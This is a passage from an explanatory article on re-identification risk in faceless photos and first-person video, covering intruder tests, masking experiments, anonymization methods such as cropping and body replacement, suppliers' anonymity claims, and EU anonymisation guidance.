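More than half of the claims that intruders felt surest about were wrong. Some were wrong because the office had deliberately swapped households between areas, and others because intruders forgot what they had written on their own forms. Video contains no such swaps, so the company's testers will probably be right more often.

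All but one of the claims concerned somebody the intruder knew, so a test with strangers alone would have missed nearly all of them. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves and their families and 36% of the time about neighbours. Some intruders tried to link information from the internet to somebody in the tables, but this produced only one claim, which was wrong.

The company asks 20 friends and relatives of participants to look through 50 clips each, with the consent of both sides, and 14 recognize the person they know. With so few testers, the true recognition rate could be from about 48% to 85%, but even at 48%, the company could not claim that the videos are anonymous to people who know the wearer.

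Testers can also leak data. Tudor and colleagues warned their intruders that websites may store searches, and that one site lets people see who has looked them up. The researchers locked away the notebooks and wiped the laptops after each session. The company's most sensitive file in the project is the gallery, because it links participants to their names. Uploading it to an outside VLM provider would disclose it, so the company runs the matching on its own computers.

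### Removing one cue at a time

The 18 correct names show that the videos can identify people, but not which part of them is responsible. The company therefore repeats the test with one cue hidden each time:

| What the matchers saw | People named, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| The whole clip | 18 |
| Camera shake removed | 18 |
| Clothing masked | 16 |
| Hands masked | 15 |
| Room masked | 5 |

The room contributed most to people being identified. Masking it protected 13 people and exposed nobody new. If the mask had made no difference, each of those 13 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and all 13 would have gone the same way only about once in 4,000 times. For clothing, the result changed for two people, which could easily be chance. A sample of 300 people is too small for the company to tell whether sleeves matter slightly or not at all.

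A tester who masks different parts of the body to see which ones identify people has to retrain the matchers for each masked version of the data. Hanisch and colleagues altered walking recordings of 57 people in several ways. Matchers trained only on the originals did no better than guessing on any altered version, but matchers trained on altered recordings did much better on most of them. A tester who masks the hands without retraining may therefore conclude that hands reveal a lot about identity, when the matcher did badly because it hadn't trained on images with black patches.

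One cue can also hide the effect of masking another. If a participant's distinctive ring and distinctive tiled wall both appear online, masking either one leaves the other, so neither row would show a drop. The remedy is to also run the test with only one cue visible. Hanisch and colleagues did this when they kept only the leg movements of their walkers, and this was among the conditions in which people were easiest to recognize. When the company keeps only the room, its matchers name 13 people, compared with two when it keeps only the hands and one when it keeps only the clothing.

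The company can then mask one part of the room at a time. Masking only the windows leaves nine people named, while masking only readable text leaves 14. The view outside is therefore a bigger problem than text such as the letters on the fridge, so the company can start with the windows.

The test should also cover information published with the videos. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* suggests that an intruder test may be appropriate when survey records have been linked to administrative ones. If the company publishes each participant's age band and region with the videos, the test's attacker should have those too, and the company should also run the test without them.

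### Reporting the result

Eighteen people out of 300 is 6%, which would be 1,200 of the 20,000. But a different random sample of 300 might have contained 12 such people, or 25. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better than the usual formula, gives a range for the true rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.06, n = 300, and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 3.8% to 9.3%, or roughly 770 to 1,860 people. Even the lower end is far above the company's 1% limit.

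A test that names nobody could still miss people who can be identified. If the true rate is r, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no nameable person is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so zero names out of 300 is still compatible with up to about 200 nameable people in the full dataset. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the company would need to test about 3,000 people and name none of them. Li and colleagues list four earlier first-person datasets for identifying wearers, with between 6 and 32 people each. Zero names out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of 9%, or about 1,800 of the company's participants.

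These figures count people, because one named clip is enough to expose a person. Counting clips would make the dataset look safer. Suppose each of the 300 people has ten clips, and the matchers recognize each of the 18 named people in four of theirs. They have then named 72 of 3,000 clips, or 2.4% instead of 6%, and the same formula gives an interval of 1.9% to 3.0%. That interval is too narrow, because ten clips from one kitchen aren't ten independent tests. A report with a large sample and a very narrow interval may have counted clips.

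The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for any bias from the 600 people who declined to take part. They may post less online than those who agreed, or they may have more to hide. The company can compare the two groups on details it already holds, such as age and region, but it can't rule out a difference.

An average can also hide a group at much greater risk. NIST recommends separate results for vulnerable people and notes that residents of sparsely populated areas may be easier to identify. Thirty of the 300 people live in places with fewer than 5,000 residents, and nine of those 30 are among the 18 named. Their rate is 30%, with an interval of about 17% to 48%, compared with 3% for the other 270 people.

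#### How many of the names were right

The best system offered a name for 24 people and was right about 18, or 75%. NIST calls this share the conditional re-identification rate and advises against releasing a dataset when it is high, even if the attacker identifies few people overall. If the system had instead offered a name for all 300 people and got the same 18 right, the attacker would have 282 wrong names and no good way to tell which 18 were right. The ICO does not consider lucky guesses like these to be disclosures of personal data.

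Only the company can calculate this rate, because outsiders don't have the true names to check against. That is a reason to publish the rate, along with the matchers used and their versions, the date, the gallery size and what the attacker knew.

### Testing again after a fix

The company masks the rooms and tests again. NIST describes the same cycle, in which the publisher changes the data and repeats the study until the results are acceptable. Tudor and colleagues report that students who tested UK reoffending data before its release matched one profile to an offender on a local news site. The data's owners then made the published figures less detailed.

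Each round of testing needs new people. If the company adjusts its masks until they protect the first 300, the masks will be fitted to those 300 kitchens and may work less well on the rest. In a fresh sample of 300, the matchers name five people, or 1.7%, which still fails. After further changes, the matchers name nobody in a third sample, and the company releases the videos.

### When a pass expires

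A year later, the company runs a newer VLM on the same videos from the third sample, and it names four people. Four out of 300 is 1.3%, or about 270 people in the full dataset.

NIST expects the probability of re-identification to rise over time, as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. With faceless pictures, better software may match a kitchen that earlier software could not, and a participant who had nothing online last year may since have posted a video of their new worktop or sold their house through a website with photos of every room.

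The ICO advises reviewing an assessment when new attacks appear, when someone releases other data that could help identify people, before new recipients get access, and when the purpose of the data changes. In its example, a public authority judges its yearly statistics about a programme to be anonymous and releases them for three years. In the fourth year, it withholds them because fewer people are taking part and press coverage has given others more reason to identify participants and made them easier to look up.

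For video, a sensible rule would be to repeat the test at least once a year and whenever a clearly stronger model comes out. Re-running the matchers takes little work if the company has kept the test clips and has its participants' consent for repeats. The company should collect the gallery again each time, because an old copy would miss anything posted since.

The ICO notes that a publisher can hardly ever take back information after a public release. The company can stop further downloads and warn its participants, but anyone who already has a copy of the videos can run newer models on it. A dataset that only just passes before a public release is therefore likely to fail later, when the company can do little about it.

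## Ways to lower the risk, and what they cost

The hypothetical cooking company had to mask thousands of kitchens after filming them, but could have avoided much of that work by lending people a plain kitchen to cook in. Publishers can also lower the risk by cropping more tightly, replacing the people in the pictures or keeping the files private. None of these methods removes every identifying cue while keeping the data fully useful.

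### A tighter crop

A tighter crop removes everything outside the new frame, including details the editor never noticed, while masking and blurring hide only what a person or software has found. Cropping a headless photo at the waist hides leg length and much of the room. Cropping a photo of a hand to the fingers removes the sleeve, the worktop and any window in the background.

Cropping a wide shot is a safer way to get a close-up than moving the camera closer. Skin and jewellery left in the frame stay visible either way, but moving closer captures far more skin detail.

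Cropping a video removes context. If it shows only the fingers, a robot trained on it can't learn where the cup was. Some editing programs hide the cropped area without deleting it, and a file can contain a small preview of the full picture, so the publisher should export a new copy and check that it contains neither.

### Choosing the clothes and the room

In 2024, Human Rights Watch changed how it films people who need anonymity for their safety, according to *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026). Its crews stopped relying on darkness or on blurring the footage afterwards. They now film people looking away from the camera, behind an object or as a shadow, and keep landmarks out of the shot. Any identifying details this keeps out of the original files can't leak from them.

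People who film volunteers can lend them plain long-sleeved shirts from a shared pool. The shirts won't match those in the volunteers' holiday photos and will barely distinguish one volunteer from another. Long sleeves also cover forearm tattoos, and volunteers can take off their rings. These steps don't hide a volunteer's build, hands or gait.

Changing the room may protect people more than changing their clothes. In the invented company's test, far more people were identified by their rooms than by their clothing, so borrowing kitchens would have helped more than borrowing shirts. But a robot trained on video of only three tidy kitchens may fail in a cluttered one. Filming in fifty rented flats would keep some of the variety without showing anybody's home, though it would cost more than letting people film themselves.

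### Masking text, marks and objects

Software finds printed text more easily than most other cues. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, 2026) trained a vision-language model to find names, addresses, phone numbers and five other kinds of private text. Their system paints over each item with the colour at the corner of the box around it. The model scored about 0.9 or higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of items it found with the share of its finds that were right.

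The test was easier than a photo of a real kitchen would be, because the researchers had used software to print invented details onto the pictures in clear fonts, much as a hospital machine prints a patient's name on a scan. A crumpled letter on a worktop is harder to read, and a distinctive tattoo or a wall of unusual tiles contains no text.

Masking part of a picture does little harm if nobody needs to study that part. It can do more harm when models train on the pictures. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a model to locate body joints on COCO, a collection of everyday photos. The model scored 65.2 after training on the originals and 52.0 after training on pictures with grey boxes over the faces. They suspect that it learned to treat the boxes as a sign of a person. In street scenes, where faces are tiny, covering them made almost no difference. Grey patches over tattoos could therefore mislead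 a model more in close-ups of hands than in wide shots.

### Why a blur is weaker than a crop

Editors often blur a tattoo or a face because it looks gentler than a solid patch, but a blur leaves information behind. Todt and colleagues at least partly reversed 11 of 15 face anonymizers with a model trained on 4,500 celebrities and tested on 300 others. The model uses inversion to undo the edit, for example by moving shuffled blocks back into place, and reconstruction to fill gaps based on general patterns in faces, such as the second eye usually having the same colour as the first.

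The researchers included one of the 11 methods, which shuffles blocks of the picture, as a deliberately easy case. Anyone with the secret key can undo two others, and a fourth, Fawkes, alters faces so slightly that people still recognize them. The remaining seven include the edits people use in practice, such as blurring, pixelation and a black bar over the eyes. Another of the seven turns random pixels grey and has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but the model reversed it almost completely. The guarantee concerns changes to single pixels, and a face is still recognizable without any one pixel.

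The four methods that best resisted reversal replace the face with a generated one or average it with other people's faces. After attempts to undo these changes, face recognition software identified no more than 15% of people from the pictures.

Cropping a photo at the neck removes every face pixel, so there is no blur to reverse and no partial face to complete. A generative model could still add a head, but the face would be invented and might resemble a stranger. Reconstructing a blurred face reveals more. When anlen and Ivens ran commercial sharpening tools on a published photo of two children with blurred faces, the tools produced plausible faces that suggested the children's age, gender and ethnicity.

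A black bar over the eyes failed to hide people's identities because the rest of the face still identified them, so cropping a photo just below the eyes may fail too. Cropping also doesn't protect a blurred tattoo lower in the picture, which the editor should cover with solid colour.

### Replacing the background

Software can replace the background with a plain wall or an invented room. This removes the furniture and the view from the window but leaves the clothes and body visible. Replacing the background is harder when people touch their surroundings. In a cooking video, for example, replacing the worktop may leave a pan with nothing under it.

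Piano and colleagues altered the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of about 13,000 news photos, with DeepPrivacy2, a widely used anonymizer, and left the backgrounds unchanged. A face recognizer found the originals of only about 2% of the altered photos. A search that compared whole pictures found 81%, and Google Lens, which anyone can use, found about 20% of the originals it had indexed.

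Their own method repaints the whole scene. It extracts the depth, the poses and a rough line drawing from the picture, then paints a new version from them with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. At the strongest setting, the whole-picture search found 19% of the originals and Google Lens found none. Each picture took about 11 seconds. With a competing method that keeps only facial traits, the whole-picture search found only 5%, but that method discards the setting and the clothes. Repainting a kitchen may also add objects that were never there, which matters if the data should record what people really do.

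### Disturbing the camera's motion

First-person video needs a different fix, because masking the picture doesn't remove the camera motion caused by the wearer's walk. Simple stabilization barely reduced the accuracy of Hoshen and Peleg's system, which identifies wearers from that motion, so a publisher has to do more than stabilize the footage.

The simplest fix is to delete the parts where the wearer walks. This removes little from a cooking video but everything useful from a video about finding one's way through a building. Lowering the frame rate also makes the walking rhythm harder to detect. People take roughly two steps a second, so software needs more than four frames a second to follow the rhythm properly. At two frames a second, most of the rhythm disappears, along with the smooth hand movements that a robot would learn from.

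A publisher can also crop every frame slightly and shift the crop to disguise the stride of the person filming. An attacker can filter out shifts that are random from one frame to the next, because steps are much slower. Slow shifts that resemble somebody else's stride would be harder to filter out, but they would need a wider margin and make the video unpleasant to watch. An attacker could still train a recognition model on video altered this way, as attackers do with blurred faces.

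Altering the video to hide the camera's movement is pointless if the publisher also releases the camera's motion-sensor readings, which record that movement directly. Hiding the movement also leaves the hands and the room visible.

### Replacing the whole body

Full-body anonymization removes more than any of these edits. *DeepPrivacy2* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2022) describes a system that first detects the people in a picture and, where it can, estimates which point on the body each pixel shows, such as the left elbow. It then erases each person, and a generator paints a new one into the hole, using the surrounding pixels and the pose as a guide. If the system can't work out the pose, another generator paints a body without it, and anyone still left gets only a new face.

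When software erases a person and generates a replacement, the generator never sees the erased pixels, so the original clothing can't show through. Diffusion methods tend to produce more convincing people, but some keep part of the original image. Zwick and colleagues generate the new figure from the original with noise added, and some of the original remains even at their recommended limit of 60% noise. Their matching example suggests that re-identification software depends heavily on clothing colour, so traces of the old colours could help it recognise the person.

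The table shows how often a re-ID model still ranked the right person first:

| Method | Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPrivacy2, in its own paper | Market-1501 | 94.4% | 44.7% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | CUHK03 | 62.4% | 8.6% |
| Heavy blur | CUHK03 | 62.4% | 9.4% |
| Aufschläger and colleagues' diffusion method | CUHK03 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Zwick and colleagues' diffusion method | CUHK03 | 62.4% | 33.4% |

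Aufschläger and colleagues ran the CUHK03 tests on a gallery of 700 people. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even 8.6% means the pictures still contain a lot of identifying information. They trained the attacker's model only on unaltered pictures, so the real risk may be higher. Results also vary between laboratories. When Zwick and colleagues repeated the Market-1501 test of DeepPrivacy2, rank-1 accuracy was similar, but mAP was 34.9%, about four times the original paper's figure.

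*My Body My Choice* (Çiftçi, Tanrıverdi and Demir, 2024) describes a system that lets people choose how they appear in a photo. Replacing the body cut rank-1 accuracy from 61.3% to 25.8%, but the right person was still among the top 20 matches for 87.1% of queries. All the published percentages fit a test with only 31 queries. The system can also delete the person and fill the gap with background, which removes every body cue but leaves the room visible. A third option leaves the person in view and changes pixels so that detection software misses them, but a neighbour could still recognise the person.

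In video, a replacement that follows the original pose also keeps the person's gait. A single missed detection can also undo the protection. If the detector misses one frame in a hundred, a minute of video at 30 frames a second shows the real person in 18 frames. In the 14 factory and office recordings tested in *Exploring AI-based Anonymization of Industrial Image and Video Data* (2024), face replacement switched on and off as people turned their heads, while body replacement stayed on throughout.

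#### What models lose when they train on replaced people

In their 2023 study, Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on altered pictures and tested them on real ones. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding people without false alarms. The first two columns measure how well a model outlines people in street scenes, and the third how well it locates body joints in everyday photos:

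| Training pictures | Cityscapes | BDD100K | COCO joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces replaced | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies replaced | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies masked | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Models lose far less accuracy when bodies are replaced than when they are masked, but the loss is still severe, mainly in recognizing people. In a separate Cityscapes test, models found cars, buses and trucks as well as before but did worse on bicycles and riders. A dataset for recognizing road damage could therefore use full-body replacement with little loss of accuracy.

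Newer generators reduce the loss in usefulness. Zwick and colleagues trained a person detector on pictures altered with their method, and it did about as well as one trained on the originals. But their method also left people more recognizable to re-ID software, so part of the gain in usefulness came from protecting privacy less. They found that blurring people improved a model that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, the opposite of what Hukkelås and Lindseth found. The two teams measured different tasks, and a publisher should test its altered pictures on the task its users care about.

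Anonymization does the most damage to recordings of manual work. In the factory recordings, DeepPrivacy2 distorted the hands and smeared the worktop between the hands and the body, so a viewer could no longer follow the task. The same distortion would make cooking videos useless for training robots, even though the cook would be well hidden.

### Looking for identifying context as well as people

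Replacing a person's body leaves other identifying details in the image, such as a company name on a van parked behind them. Aufschläger and colleagues built a system to find such details. It first uses ordinary detectors to find people and number plates. A vision-language model then describes each person's pose, build and action, and picks new clothing colours at random. A diffusion model generates the replacement from that description.

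Three programs run by language models then take turns. One looks for other objects that could identify somebody, one repaints them, and one tracks what remains. They stop after at most three rounds. The system leaves traffic signs alone because they are public information.

On 1,525 street pictures, this second stage found 1,107 items that the first had missed, including 635 vehicle markings, 418 signs and other text, and 37 items such as windows showing the inside of a home. Nobody has checked these finds against human judgement. In a separate test on pictures with hand-marked private regions, the VLM covered only 26% of the private area, compared with 78% for a detector trained on that dataset.

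The system is also slow, taking 133.5 seconds per picture on two powerful graphics cards. One minute of video at 30 frames a second would take nearly three days if the system treated every frame separately. It deliberately keeps pose and build so that the data stays useful, and the researchers accept that acquaintances may still recognize people. For now, it could suggest things for a human editor to cover, but it can't replace the editor.

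### Releasing measurements, or limiting who gets the files

Some users don't need pictures. A robot, for example, might learn a grip from the positions of the finger joints over time. A file of those positions wouldn't show sleeves, tiles or tattoos, but it would still record movement, and gait systems can identify people from the movement of their joints alone. Embeddings are no safer, since Metz and colleagues could infer gender from them. Releasing only measurements also limits later research, because without the pictures nobody can correct the software's mistakes or train a model that needs images of the scene.

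Another approach is to release disguised pictures that approved users can restore. In *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images*, Zhang, Ye and Yang (2022) train three networks together. One disguises the picture, one restores it, and one matches people across disguised and original pictures. The method is meant for police investigations, where officers need both to match people and to restore pictures. The design has a serious flaw for a public dataset, because anyone who obtains the matching network can link records without restoring any pictures.

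*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes a way to disguise faces and later recover a recognizable face. At a false match rate of 0.1%, face recognition systems accepted 91–99.6% of true pairs in the original pictures and fewer than 1% after the disguise. The disguise protects people only while the means of recovery stays secret, a risk that permanently cropping out the face avoids.

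Controlled access leaves the pictures unchanged, so the data keeps its full value, but protection depends on the people admitted. Approved researchers work on the publisher's computers under a contract that forbids identification, and the publisher can log what they do and withdraw access. This suits data that a later model might use to identify people, because the publisher can close the collection when a new test shows that this is possible. Controlled access takes staff time, slows research and reduces the number of users, since small laboratories may not get through the application. A publisher can also release joint positions to everyone and video only to approved researchers.

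### Solid blocks or a picture that keeps its meaning

Practitioners disagree about how far editing should go. The experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted recommended using solid blocks of colour to cover everything that identifies someone, including bodies, tattoos, number plates and buildings. They reasoned that no future tool can recover pixels that have been removed.

Human rights groups publish pictures to make viewers believe what happened and care about it, and anlen and Ivens worry that putting black rectangles over faces would weaken both effects. As a compromise, they took footage of a child crying in an ambulance, replaced the child's face with a generated one and blurred it. When they reversed the blur, they saw an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. The method hid the child's identity, but an organisation that puts invented faces into evidence may lose credibility. Anlen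 and Ivens also describe layering several edits, such as shrinking the picture, adding noise and covering more than the face, which makes reversal harder but not impossible.

Researchers who build datasets have another reason to avoid blocks. Piano and colleagues want a distinctive hairstyle or tattoo to change without disappearing, so that the picture keeps its cultural meaning. Altered faces can look natural and still protect people. When Todt and colleagues asked 450 people to rate them, DeepPrivacy, an earlier face-replacement system, scored above average for naturalness, and it was hard to reverse.

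When a picture already leaves out the face, the remaining choice is mostly how to hide details such as a tattoo, a jacket or a window. If the picture is evidence, a solid block is better than a replacement, because viewers can see that something is missing and nothing has been invented. If models must learn from the covered area, replacement is usually better, as the training scores show. If the identifying detail is the reason for the picture, as with a rare birthmark in a medical study, either method would remove what the picture is meant to show. The publisher then needs to control access to the picture or get the person's informed agreement to be identifiable.

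The best measure depends on the framing, since each kind of picture leaves a different main cue:

| Framing | Main cue that remains | Most useful measure | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still photo cropped at the neck | Clothing and room | Shared plain clothes and a plain room at recording | Variety |
| Still photo from behind | Hair, ears and clothing | A hood or a crop below the head, with plain clothes | Head position |
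| Walking video without the face | Gait | Stills, or controlled access if the walk matters | Movement, or the number of users |
| Close-up of a hand | Skin, rings and tattoos | A tighter crop from a wide shot, with solid blocks over marks | Context and fine detail |
| Clinical close-up | Nearby marks and hidden file data | A crop to the lesion and a clean file | The lesion's surroundings |
| First-person video at home | Room, windows and text | A borrowed room, or masks over the background | Realism |
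| First-person video while walking | Camera motion | Deleting the walking parts | Everything learned from walking |
| Person in a street | Location and clothing | Full-body replacement plus a repainted or cropped background | Accuracy on people, and the real setting |

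## Judging a developer's claim that training data is anonymous

Filming people in borrowed kitchens and plain shirts makes them harder to identify, but robot developers pay for video from thousands of real homes and workplaces. They want this variety because a robot that learns by imitating people tends to fail in rooms and with objects that were not in its training data. Workers record most of this video with cameras they wear, which leave their faces out of frame, so a developer may be tempted to call the footage anonymous.

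Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, pays gig workers to film their tasks with a small camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. According to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), the company says its network recorded more than a million hours in its first month of beta testing, and it wants more than ten million by March 2027. It says three of the top five AI labs are customers but won't name them, citing non-disclosure agreements, so people who film for it may never learn who holds their footage.

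Much of the filming happens in India, where workers don't always have a choice. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur where men hand out cameras to staff. One packer, who earns $90 a month, had worn a camera three times without learning that the video would train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Objectways, a Karur company, gathers such footage and sells it to AI developers. Other people know what they are filming for and are paid by the hour. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) describes a US staffing company that pays market traders to wear head cameras as they work.

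EU data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data. A developer that can truthfully call its training data anonymous therefore escapes most of its duties under that law, and the people filmed lose the right to see their footage or have it deleted.

### Claims that anyone with the files can check

Several suppliers describe particular steps instead of promising anonymity. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of how well AI answers questions about long first-person recordings, used Meta's *EgoBlur* software to blur faces and number plates, followed by a manual check for missed faces. Anyone with the videos can repeat that check. Meta presents *EgoBlur* as a tool for hiding personally identifiable information and gives faces and number plates as examples. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that it blurred "identifying information" while leaving tattoos and kitchens visible.

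*Ego-OSCAR* (2026), a collection of 1,462 recordings of chores such as cooking and laundry, is unusually frank about who is in its videos. Everyone who wore a camera had consented, and software blurred faces and screens, but household members and visitors "do appear". A reader can then ask whether the people who never wore a camera agreed to the release.

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for one of the largest open datasets, which has 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people. Models inspect one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents. If they flag a face in two or more inspected frames in a row, the software cuts out that stretch with a five-second margin. If they flag a face only once, the software withholds the whole segment.

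The rule is cautious once a model has flagged something, but a model can flag a face only in the frames it inspects. The videos contain about 1.09 billion frames, and the models inspect between 0.6% and 1.7% of them. If a colleague's face is visible for one second, it appears in an inspected frame about half the time at the faster rate and about one time in six at the slower rate. The rule also concerns "faces of other people", so a buyer should ask whether it covers the wearer's own face in a mirror.

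#### A face-blurring claim that failed

The best-documented failure involves ordinary web pictures. In 2023 the DataComp project released CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to web pictures with their captions, for training models that match pictures with text. *DataComp* (2023) presented face blurring as an extra privacy safeguard. The team tested its face detector on 3,293 pictures from the collection and on a standard set of face photos, where the detector found the central face every time.

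Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited the collection in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) and estimated that the detector had missed at least 100 million pictures of real faces. In the project's own earlier test, the detector's recall was 90.5%, so it missed roughly one in eleven pictures with faces. At that rate, it would miss about 100 million pictures if one in twelve across the collection showed a face. The standard face photos were a poor guide because large faces in the middle of a picture are the easiest to find.

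Three other findings apply to any set of training pictures. First, the blurring was optional. CommonPool contains links, so users download the original pictures and can switch the blur off, and the coordinates that guide the blur show anyone where the faces are. Second, models trained on the blurred pictures could still predict race and gender much better than chance. The DataComp team suspected either missed faces or clues outside the face, and in faceless video only clues outside the face could be the cause. Third, blurring faces left personal text in the pictures. Hong and colleagues estimated that at least 136,000 pictures showed people's résumés, and also found passport and credit card numbers.

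### Claims that promise more than the evidence supports

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* ends its description of the privacy measures with the words "ensuring no privacy violations". The 2025 study took more care than most. Its 350 participants followed scripts, removed identifying items before filming and had nobody else in the background, and at least three annotators reviewed every video. These steps reduce what the camera records, but none of them tests whether someone could match the participants' hands or rooms to other pictures. When Li and colleagues tried such matching on other first-person clips, their fine-tuned models ranked outside footage of the right wearer first about half the time.

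Other claims cover only the metadata, the information stored alongside the video. *EgoTools* (2026), a set of first-person videos of people using tools, comes with a promise that its metadata leaves out names, contact details and other identifying information. This is good practice and easy to check, but it doesn't cover identifying details in the video itself, such as a name on a certificate on a workshop wall.

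#### Identifiers without names

Amirian and colleagues use the phrase "no contributor identity" and label contributors with pseudonymous identifiers, codes that stand in for names. A reader can't look up a name in the file, but the codes link all of one person's clips. They report that the median contributor recorded 21 minutes and that anyone can recompute such figures from the released tables, which is possible only if the tables show which recordings came from the same person.

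Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) sorts its files into folders by factory and then by worker. Amirian and colleagues list it at 100,405 hours, with an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,200 workers. The folders group each worker's clips together and keep them with those of the worker's colleagues, which an attacker would otherwise find hard to do. Someone who recognizes the factory from a single sign has only its staff to choose from, and body-matching software that is too inaccurate to identify a person in a whole city can do well in a group of 50.

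*Ego-OSCAR* replaces each contributor's identity with a salted hash, a scrambled code made from the identity plus secret extra text. The extra text stops an attacker from scrambling a list of likely names and looking for matching codes. But if a contributor has the same code in every session, the sessions are still linked.

#### Sensor readings

Hoshen and Peleg identified walkers from camera shake alone, and several suppliers publish a more direct record of the same movement. HubEgo-100K includes accelerometer and gyroscope readings taken about 100 times a second. *SuperMemory-VQA* includes motion readings, the path of the camera and a 3D map of the surroundings, so blurring its video would not hide the shape of the room. A promise about faces doesn't cover motion readings, which probably reveal little about someone sitting at a sewing machine but may reveal a lot about a plumber walking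 through a house.

#### Rules for users

The draft page for Lightwheel's planned release, *EgoSuite Open1.0K*, forbids users to identify participants or reconstruct sensitive locations. Voxel51 asks users of its *Egocentric 10K Subset*, a repackaged sample of Build AI's earlier dataset, to add their own privacy protections before sharing anything they make from it. Such rules may discourage honest researchers, but they don't change what the pictures show. A ban on identifying participants even suggests that the supplier thinks they could be identified.

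### People who see the footage before release

A claim that a finished dataset is anonymous doesn't cover the people who handled the raw files. Creative Collaboration's *Meta workers forced to review intimate videos taken by Ray-Ban smart glasses* (2026) summarizes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers into how Meta labels video for AI training. Workers in Kenya said they had to analyze clips filmed with the company's smart glasses. The clips included nudity, sex, bathrooms and bank details.

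The article shows that reviewers watched footage of wearers who believed they were alone, but it doesn't describe a reviewer working out who a wearer was, so it isn't evidence about identification rates. Robot-training video goes through the same kind of labelling, and even a perfect final edit wouldn't protect a contributor from an annotator who saw a letter on the table before somebody masked it.

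### When EU law treats a person as identifiable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, explains its test for anonymity in Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that come before the rules. A person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

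The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains this test in detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. On live security video, "the person in the suit with the dog" identifies that person. Similarly, a photo of a football team that leaves out the players' heads can still identify a player if only one has an arm in plaster.

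The risk of identification has to be insignificant in practice, though not zero, for instance because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time and money. That argument is getting weaker, since Lermen and colleagues' agent cost only a few dollars per person, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper still.

Some common defences also carry little weight in the draft:

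- A contract that forbids identification, like Lightwheel's, does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical measures.
- A supplier should be wary of arguing that nobody would bother, because motives change and are hard to prove.
- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. If one HubEgo-100K contributor in a thousand were identifiable, that would be about 12 people, and the supplier would have to treat the whole set as personal data unless it handled their videos separately.

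The EDPB also tells organisations not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable.

#### Three criteria, applied to first-person video

The draft treats data as safely anonymous if it meets three criteria. The first, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. A record is everything in the data that is known to concern the same individual. If each contributor has a code and an hour of video, the record includes their hands, tools, room and working habits, and two contributors are very unlikely to share the same combination. First-person video sorted by person therefore almost always fails this criterion.

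A supplier can meet the second, No Linkage, if nobody has recorded similar information about the same person in another setting. Video of a bare workbench might qualify, but video of a kitchen would not if the same kitchen appears in a property advert.

The third, No Inference, is met if nobody could use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person. Working out where a contributor lives from the view through their window would be a breach, but learning from the videos that watchmakers hold tweezers in a certain way would not, because that is general knowledge about watchmakers.

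A dataset that fails a criterion may still be anonymous. The supplier then has to examine whether someone could single out the people in it, and may take into account who will actually hold the data.

### Whose abilities count

The EU's highest court addressed that question on 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the rescue of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* explains that the SRB's privacy statement didn't mention this transfer. The court accepted that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

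The SRB still lost on the point that matters most to workers, the duty to tell people who will receive their data. As the EDPB describes the ruling, that duty depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data. The SRB knew the names, so it had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Under the same reasoning, a robot-data supplier covered by the GDPR has to tell the people it films who will receive the video, even if the buyers can't identify them. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU even when the people filmed live elsewhere.

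Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) sums up the practical result: one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. For first-person video without faces, the draft would probably work out like this:

| Who holds the video | What they can do | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier that pays the wearers | Look up the name behind each code | Personal data |
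| An annotation firm working on the supplier's instructions | Perhaps nothing, but the supplier's abilities count | Personal data |
| A robot developer with no names, locked servers and no right to pass the files on | Compare the video with other pictures it holds or can find | Possibly anonymous, if a test supports it |
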